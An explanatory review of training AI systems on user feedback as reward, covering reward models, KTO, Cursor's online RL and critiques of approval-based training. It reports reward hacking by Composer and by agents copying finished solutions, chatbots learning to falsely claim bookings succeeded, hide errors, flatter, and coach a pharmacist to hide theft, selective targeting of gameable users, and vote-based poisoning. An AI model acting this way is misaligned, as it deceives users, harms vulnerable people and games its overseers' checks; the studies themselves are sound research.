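# Human users as a reward signal for training AI: reliability, noise, bias and cost

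## How a user's reaction becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. In its standard form, the judgements come from people hired to give them. A chatbot's users also provide judgements without being paid when they press a thumbs-up button, keep or delete the code it wrote, or type an irritated reply. Developers disagree about how far to trust these reactions in training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the likely causes.

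### Training by reward

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the next word across a very large body of writing. This trains the model to continue documents rather than to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large pretrained model from Meta that received a prompt about who was US president in 2006. The model gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses.

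Reinforcement learning comes next, and here the model trains on its own writing. Developers give it a prompt, it writes one or more responses, and each response receives a number, the reward. An update to the parameters then makes high-scoring responses likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write the usual objective as an average reward minus a penalty:

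E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, a policy may gain reward while getting worse at things as basic as grammar.

People cannot supply all these rewards by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta in which the policy went through about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts, with four candidate responses to each prompt. That is about five million responses to score within a day or two. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human judgements, train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. Because the policy is trained on predicted human reactions,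 it can pick up both the reward model's errors and any faults in the reactions themselves.

### Users and annotators

Annotators are paid to judge outputs by written guidelines, whereas users react to outputs while using the system for their own purposes. Annotators are expensive. Lambert puts one of the smaller contracts at around $500,000, and describes intricate instruction documents and weekly deliveries over about six weeks. In return, the developer can choose the prompts, require annotators to read two answers carefully side by side, and throw out bad batches.

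Researchers have none of this control over users, but users know things that an annotator can only guess at, such as what they meant by the question and whether the advice worked. Han and colleagues object to relying on annotators because the guidelines reflect what researchers think people want, which may differ from what people actually want. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

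Some user feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a star score. The rest is implicit, and developers infer it from behaviour. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on what programmers do after the model has acted. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report measures that include whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. A follow-up can be quite specific. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet and then has to write "I said YES or NO only."

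A user's mouse movements and gaze may also carry information about their preferences. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and used webcams to track gaze while 59 people read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The readers were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the result is better evidence that such signals exist than of what ordinary users would produce.

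### Two routes to a reward model

The older route starts from comparisons. Someone sees two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each response a score, r_A and r_B, and the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the prompt is about getting red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person would pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Each vote for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, and each vote for B narrows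 it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 people in 100 choose A, these changes cancel out and the scores stay the same.

Only the gap between scores matters, so 102 and 101 would work as well as 2 and 1. The gap measures how often people prefer A, not how much better A is. If 90 out of 100 raters prefer A for its tidy bullet points, the gap grows to about 2.2, regardless of what the bullet points contain.

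The other method predicts whether a single response will receive a given reaction. The reward model produces a score u and converts it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The penalty is −log p if the reaction occurred and −log(1 − p) if it did not. Han and colleagues built such a model for the heart, or "Love", reaction in Meta's AI chatbot, using a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so they raised the share of hearted examples to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. They labeled every response without a heart as zero, which groups bad answers with good ones whose readers moved on without reacting.

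Comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so any effect of the prompt on people's mood cancels out. With a yes/no model, it doesn't. Hearts at Meta clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them when ending a conversation warmly, so a dull reply to "thank you" may well outscore an excellent reply about tax. The damage is limited because the policy cannot choose its prompts and training can compare responses to the same one. But the model will still give higher scores to responses with features that merely accompany happy conversations.

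Chat products still mostly produce yes/no data, because they show one answer at a time. A comparison requires the system to write two answers and the user to read both, and users have limited patience for that. Google shows side-by-side responses in AI Studio only occasionally, according to its *Feedback policies*. Even when users see two answers, the choice can be hard. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT offered him and notes that the two were very close in content. Image generators are the exception. Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for every prompt, and users can pick a favourite at a glance.

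*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes most feedback in practice as a thumbs up or down on a single response. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this kind of yes/no data more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons between responses. Their method, KTO, trains the language model directly on these labels, without a separate reward model. It matched or beat a leading comparison-based method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. But they ran those tests mostly on public preference datasets, and ratings from a live product are likely to be messier.

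### Noise, bias, calibration and selection

Noise is random error. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a bathroom scale whose reading depends on where you put your feet. A user who hits the wrong thumb or is in a bad mood adds noise to a chatbot's ratings. You can't detect noise in a single rating because it is a statistical phenomenon, as Daniel Kahneman put it in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Averaging more ratings reduces it. If single scale readings scatter by about 2 pounds, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by about 0.2 pounds, because the error falls with the square root of the number of readings.

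Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. A scale that always reads four pounds low is biased, and weighing yourself a hundred times will only make you more confident of the wrong number. Lambert names several biases in preference data, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that agree with the reader. Bias is also harder to detect than noise, because measuring it requires knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues point out that you can measure noise without knowing the answer, by having several people judge the same case.

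Calibration is how closely a person's confidence or approval matches how often the answers they trust are right. A friend who is "absolutely certain" of every turning but correct about seven times in ten is poorly calibrated, and so is a user who gives a thumbs-up to 90 of 100 legal answers when 60 are correct. Calibration can fail even when there is no bias on average, because too much confidence in some answers may cancel out too little in others. A reward model trained on such approval will still overrate the first group and underrate the second.

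Selection arises because people who leave feedback differ from those who don't. Delighted and furious diners write restaurant reviews, while those who had a decent meal usually don't. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 900 are content and 100 are annoyed. If 1% of the content users and 20% of the annoyed ones leave a rating, the developer receives 9 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Even if every rating is honest, 69% are negative, although only 10% of users are annoyed. With ten times as many users, the percentages would be the same. Privacy settings can add to the effect. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate a response, and the feedback then includes the whole conversation. The company may therefore learn from these people only in the conversations they chose to rate.

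### How much weight users get

Almost every developer has reward signals other than users' reactions. OpenAI says its rewards take into account correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and that the relative weights of these factors shape the resulting model. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, with both of those reward models trained on annotators' judgements, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart reaction.

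A simplified sum with invented scores shows how the weight given to predicted hearts can change which response is preferred. Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted hearts, response B scores 0.7 and 0.6, and the two are equally safe. If helpfulness has a fixed weight of 0.7, A wins by 0.58 to 0.55 with a hearts weight of 0.1, but B wins by 0.67 to 0.62 with a hearts weight of 0.3. The preference flips at a hearts weight of 0.175, and nothing in the data shows whether that is the right threshold.

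*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, describes training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a Bradley-Terry model of trained annotators' choices. The team treated predictions of user behaviour as auxiliary because they found that user data stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. They kept two of the signals they tried, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used those to select training examples.

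Developers commonly check the result with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week. Because users are assigned at random, the test is good evidence of what caused a change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence of quality, because it usually counts the same sorts of reaction that went into the reward. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart model's average score closely predicted the change in hearts from live users (a correlation of 0.95), but users can give a heart to a wrong answer.

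### Three positions

One position is to learn from users directly because, as Jackson and colleagues argue, any simulated user introduces error that real users do not. Another is to keep users' approval out of the reward, because a policy that maximises approval can win it by pleasing people in ways that harm them. The third is to let models write most of the feedback. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) support this on the grounds that trained annotators are expensive and people have difficulty judging systems that outperform them.

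Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors in user ratings are mostly noise, which more data would fix, or mostly bias and selection, which it would not. Free ratings are also less of a bargain if users rate only one response in a thousand. Another question is whether people approve of what is accurate and good for them. The case for model-written feedback depends heavily on whether users tell a model anything it could not have worked out alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that they do. Some companies have already trained deployed chatbots on user approval, and all three camps have to explain the results.

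## The case for learning directly from users

The case for training on users' reactions starts from a weakness of using annotators, who judge answers to requests they did not make. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI assistant had ignored an existing function and written a new one: "I wrote it specifically for this." An annotator who read the new function might well have approved of it, and would have had little reason to look for the old one.

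### What users know

Han and colleagues distrust annotators' guidelines and think the problem gets worse with scale, because a system with very many users serves people with different goals and values. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), from other researchers at Meta, makes a similar case for learning from ordinary conversations.

A study of emotions gives a rough idea of how much an outsider can miss. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labeled the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", and outside annotators then labeled the same posts. Agreement between the two ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, though their agreement with the writers was also low to fair. Judging a stranger's emotions is harder than checking their code,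 and an annotator with enough time may find bugs that the user never will. The argument against annotators is therefore stronger for judging what the user wanted than for judging whether the answer is right.

Users' complaints seem to be mostly fair, at least among professionals. Alibaba's Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A language model labeled 76.6% of the engineers' replies to the assistant as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Few were positive because satisfied engineers tend to go straight to their next request. The same model judged 98.9% of the users' evaluations reasonable, but it worked from trimmed transcripts and did not run the code. Senior engineers are also among the best-informed users.

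Supporters also point out that feedback grows with use. When a product's users double, so do their reactions, without the developer having to pay for more annotations. Cursor's autocomplete system, Tab, for example, handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The last argument is that users are hard to simulate. Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments, where they can reproduce a programmer's files and terminal quite faithfully, but not the programmer, who may change her mind halfway through or forget to mention a constraint. Jackson and colleagues give this as the main reason for training Composer, Cursor's coding agent, on live use.

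### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer is about to do, so Tab also has to recognise when to show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an earlier solution from GitHub Copilot, a separate filter that scored each situation on eleven features and hid the suggestion if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead used a reward to teach the model itself not to produce bad suggestions.

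In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing earns 0, so a model that maximises reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Developers can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. If rejections carried no penalty, the model would gain from showing even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance, and programmers would soon turn the tool off.

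Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. This is probably necessary, because a model could otherwise get easy acceptances by suggesting closing brackets.

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which estimates the change in the model's parameters that would raise its average reward:

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or silence), R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives that action. In effect, the formula nudges the probability of each action up or down in proportion to its reward, then averages the nudges. The average on the right must be over the current model's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one.

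Old data doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose programmers accept suggestion A 35% of the time and suggestion B 15% of the time, so A earns 0.10 on average and B loses 0.10. A model that offers A nine times in ten averages 0.08. If an update meant for a different situation accidentally makes the model offer B nine times in ten, its true average falls to −0.08, but the average in the old logs is still 0.08. Developers can correct for small shifts by reweighting the logs, but the logs contain no reactions to suggestions that nobody saw. Cursor therefore sends each new version to users and collects fresh data before the next update, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours.

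The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to 537.

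When a programmer rejects a code suggestion, the rejection doesn't show what they wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that tries to recover this from the code the programmer ends up with. When the autocomplete model makes a suggestion, the system records the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes whatever is now between those two markers and has a language model trim it to a suitable length. The autocomplete model is then trained to produce that code. Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, an Echo-trained model reached 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained on conventional data. Some of the gain may come from the filtering, which the team kept improving throughout.

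### Composer and its two hacks

Composer takes on larger jobs than Tab, such as editing files, running commands and talking to the programmer, so its work can't be judged by a single keypress. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from conversations with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It uses these to adjust the model, runs the new version through a set of coding tests, and releases it if none of the results are noticeably worse. The loop takes about five hours. Even when all the data comes from the current model, the signal is noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress.

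In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues report these modest gains without baseline rates or margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may have put users in a better mood. Still, a developer that can release several versions a day doesn't need each one to be a large improvement.

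Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The model reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. A real attempt would earn −0.6 on average, while a broken call would earn 0, so the model would do better by making a broken call. Tab's designers had set a reward of 0 for making no suggestion so that the model would hold back when its chances were poor. With Composer, Cursor accidentally created another way to earn 0, then fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

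In the other, less obvious hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not at any point make another question worse than an attempt, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

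### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object when they don't get it. Each hack therefore serves as a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training system.

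In both cases the hack arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and users' objections do not seem to have corrected it. Users presumably noticed when a broken tool call ended their task, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance did not affect the reward. Users who received a sensible-sounding question may simply have answered it. Cursor's engineers caught the second hack by watching a chart of editing rates. Dong and colleagues call the acceptance rate "un-gamifiable", but they did not test the claim, because they trained their model to imitate finished code and never rewarded it for acceptances.

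The reply works better for failures that users can see. If the program crashes, the programmer will complain or undo the edit, and the reward will fall. But many faults take longer to appear. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Intel's librealsense project where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The bug stayed in the code for more than three weeks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it would have been rewarded for such an edit long before anyone fixed the bug.

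Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that AI assistants had written in more than 6,000 public projects. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Most problems were minor, since 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. But programmers had kept all of the problems for at least a while, and 22.7% of those tracked were still there in the latest version.

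AI-written code is not unusually bad by these standards. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers reversed 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.6% of human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that accepted contributions from agents were less likely than human ones to contain a change that later caused a bug, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of four periods.

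But rewarding edits that persist is useful for training only if programmers keep good edits more often than bad ones. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects and found that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would modify an agent's code than the code itself. An edit to a file that nobody opens will survive whether or not it is good. The study covered much longer periods than Cursor's five-hour loop, but the same problem probably affects any reward for edits that persist.

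Cursor combines users' reactions with other signals. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes an outer loop in which the company uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find what to improve. In an inner loop, the model trains on difficult tasks with rewards from tests, written criteria and model judges. This arrangement uses people's knowledge of what they want without asking them to certify that the code is correct. Robinson reports that agents still gamed the rewards by searching a project's history for finished solutions to the problems they were supposed to solve.

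### Purchases and objections

Shopping provides a test outside programming, and its outcomes are clearer than those of most conversations. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They first trained a small language model on about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products, and its reward depended on where it ranked the one the customer bought. The reward was 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 if the product was not in the top ten.

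They then trained the assistant on customers' replies to unsatisfactory answers. In about two-thirds of these examples, the customer stated a requirement that the assistant could have inferred from their profile, the conversation or common sense. A copy of the model that could see the customer's reply guided a copy that couldn't see it, word by word, towards an answer that would have met the objection.

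| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Objections resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Objections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then objections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Each kind of feedback mainly improved the thing it measured. The model learned what people buy from purchases and how to handle complaints from objections, with little carryover between the two. A developer who collected only the easier signal would have missed most of the gain from the other.

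These results come from old logs, and no customers used the trained model. The customers in those logs had chosen from products that the original assistant found for them, so the model may partly have learned to reproduce that assistant's influence on their choices. People also buy a product before they know whether it is any good, and the reward took no account of returns.

Another language model judged whether an answer resolved an objection, and one of the published examples suggests that it accepted answers too easily. A customer wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day. The original assistant offered sets from brands including NASA Marvel and Playboy, all marked for delivery the next day. The trained model recommended sets from the same two brands, said that they met the same-day requirement, and received credit for resolving the problem. These may have been different products,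 so the claim could have been true. The judge had only the text to go on, whereas a customer would have known by that evening whether the parcel had arrived, which is a good reason to ask customers.

### When users are good judges

Users are most reliable when the task is concrete, its consequences arrive quickly and they have to deal with any mistakes themselves. A programmer with a broken build, for example, knows what the program should do, sees the error message within minutes and has to fix the problem herself. Dong and colleagues base their method on this, calling users "accountable stakeholders" who will turn a flawed suggestion into working code because they are responsible for the result. But they concede that the code a programmer keeps may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround before a deadline.

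Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will increasingly work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work. However, it would come too late to show which of several hundred steps went wrong.

Security is a harder case, because the person who accepts the code may never be harmed by the mistake. Liu and colleagues describe a Copilot edit to a networking tool that ran a system command unsafely. If outside input reached that command, an attacker could run commands of their own. The tool could still work normally, so a programmer would have no reason to complain, and the people running the software would bear most of the risk.

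In companionship and casual conversation, there may be no error message to show that a response was bad. Meta has trained a chatbot on heart reactions, but Nie and colleagues describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question. Users can report fairly reliably that they enjoyed a conversation, but they may need months to find out whether the advice in it was good, and by then they are unlikely to go back and change their rating.

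## The case against rewarding user approval

Critics of training on user approval worry that it will teach a model to give bad advice that users approve of. They consider this a bigger problem than the single wrong label a developer gets when a user gives bad advice a thumbs-up. They argue that it could happen even without a malicious model or a careless developer.

Training on user approval makes whatever earned approval more likely. A response can earn approval by serving the user, as a correct answer does, or by influencing the user, as flattery or a false report that a job is done can. The reward records only the approval, so training reinforces both in the same way. A model that tries enough different responses will therefore drift towards influencing users wherever that earns approval more easily than good work does.

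Suppose a chatbot fails to book a flight. If it admits this, 30 users in 100 approve, and if it says the flight is booked, 80 do. If the model occasionally writes slightly misleading replies, training on approval will reinforce them and lead it to lie more, even without a deliberate strategy.

The case against rewarding user approval is strongest when users cannot check the answer or would rather not. It is much weaker when honest work is the easier way to get approval, as it often is in coding.

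A system can also influence users' preferences, not just a single rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that standard methods treat these preferences as fixed, and so may reward a system for changing them. For example, a news chatbot could make a reader angrier about politics, then get approval for the angry news the reader now enjoys. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. All eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, so a better definition of the reward may not solve the problem.

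### Agreement, short-sightedness and bad faith

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why users might reward bad behaviour. One is that people like to hear their own views confirmed. Users often reveal those views in their questions, so a chatbot's answer can be made to match them. For example, one of the paper's simulated users, worried about screens in classrooms, asks "Don't you think we need to focus more on these basic skills". An answer that agrees has a good chance of getting a thumbs-up, whatever the evidence on handwriting shows.

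Users also rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot and simulated customers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customers had to ask about them. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if their purchase lacked the feature they needed, and up to 1 if it was suitable, with less if they paid more than necessary.

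When the ratings came right after the conversation, training raised customers' satisfaction, but their true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three products had it.

Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave a rating, and both satisfaction and the true score rose. An imperfect simulation can still help because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so rosier claims do not earn the chatbot higher ratings. The chatbot trained this way also did better in a study with real participants. But whether someone should have left their husband is much harder to simulate than whether a television has the right resolution.

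Some users rate in bad faith. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user can use votes to plant false claims or insecure coding patterns in a model trained on feedback.

### When users see only part of the work

User approval can be unreliable even when users are careful and honest, because they often cannot see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer and the user reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation looks the same in the log as no attempt at all.

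Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 2 to the user and leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. A failure with an error message is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because she will waste an afternoon discovering it. If the installation works half the time, an agent that reports errors is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and an agent that hides them is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

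The user has to guess what a blank log means. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, she values a blank log at −0.3, which is better than the −1 she gives an error message. She then values the agent that hides errors at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, and the honest one still at 0.5. Although her only mistake is not knowing how this agent behaves, training on her ratings will favour hiding errors unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure above one in three.

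The general result follows from a short equation. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs the average value that users would infer from what they see:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Here E⁺ is the average amount by which users overestimate the policy's results, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate them. Given unlimited ratings, standard training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. If that isn't the best policy, it must look better than the best one (higher J_obs) while being worse (lower J). Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger than the best policy's, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

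Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and users overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value so that users underestimate it less. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, so the adviser is well informed but they have no time to plan the next step. A software agent might likewise fill its log with unwanted detail because a short log would make it look idle.

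Collecting more ratings does not help, since the result already assumes unlimited data. A developer who knew what users believe when they see each log could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated tests, this correction found the best policy three times, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the failed test, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer could not learn from the ratings that the user disliked suppression. Real developers would also have to learn what users believe, which differs from person to person.

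### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn such behaviour. They used KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each rated response, the method computes r, the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become since training began. It compares r with a reference point z, which is the average of r over the model's own responses. In a simple form, the penalty for each response is:

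1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

In this formula, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), and f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Reducing the penalty makes liked responses more probable and disliked ones less probable. The curve flattens at both ends, so training has little further effect on a response whose probability has already changed a lot, and β sets how soon this happens. Developers can also give the two kinds of rating different weights. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched a comparison-based method even with up to 90% fewer positive examples, which is useful when thumbs-ups are rare.

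The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from another language model, which played the user and scored each conversation from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot trained on these, and the updated version held the next round of conversations. Williams and colleagues used this method because the simulated users were very bad at giving thumbs sparingly when asked to.

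In the therapy setting, people described problems such as drinking, gambling or violence and rated the chatbot highly if it supported what they wanted to do, so the model learned to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan "clever" and told her how to hide it from her colleagues.

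In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, to continue as if there had been no error, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

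Users who asked for advice on actions were less committed and wondered whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.

In the political setting, the model already agreed with users a good deal before training. Afterwards it agreed strongly even with extreme views.

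These changes appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training. Longer conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behavior much worse, but Williams and colleagues found training unstable at that length and think better methods would change the result.

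### Singling out susceptible users

Not everyone with a gambling problem will reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Most were independent people who rated good advice highly. The rest were "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, and their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

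A hypothetical example shows why the majority did not protect the minority. Suppose the 98% of users who are independent rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the 2% who are gameable rate good advice 3 and encouragement 9. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 7.90, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. Giving each group what it likes earns 8.02. The majority's ratings stop the model from encouraging everyone, but they don't stop it from encouraging only the gameable users if it can tell the groups apart.

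In further experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues removed the profiles, so the model could tell the groups apart only by their messages. It did so easily when the messages made the difference fairly clear. When the difference was subtle, it did poorly with a single message but succeeded with two turns of conversation. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to use their later replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

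The model even learned to identify gameable users by their favourite colour when the profiles contained no other clue. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster with these profiles than with ones that described people as gullible, perhaps because safety training had made it more careful with users described as vulnerable.

Paid annotators have weaknesses too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't target the individuals most likely to fall for them. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations may have detailed information about its user, which it could use to choose tricks that work on that person.

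### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was going away.

Next they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations but treating them as thumbs-down examples. The filters often helped, but no version was best in every case.

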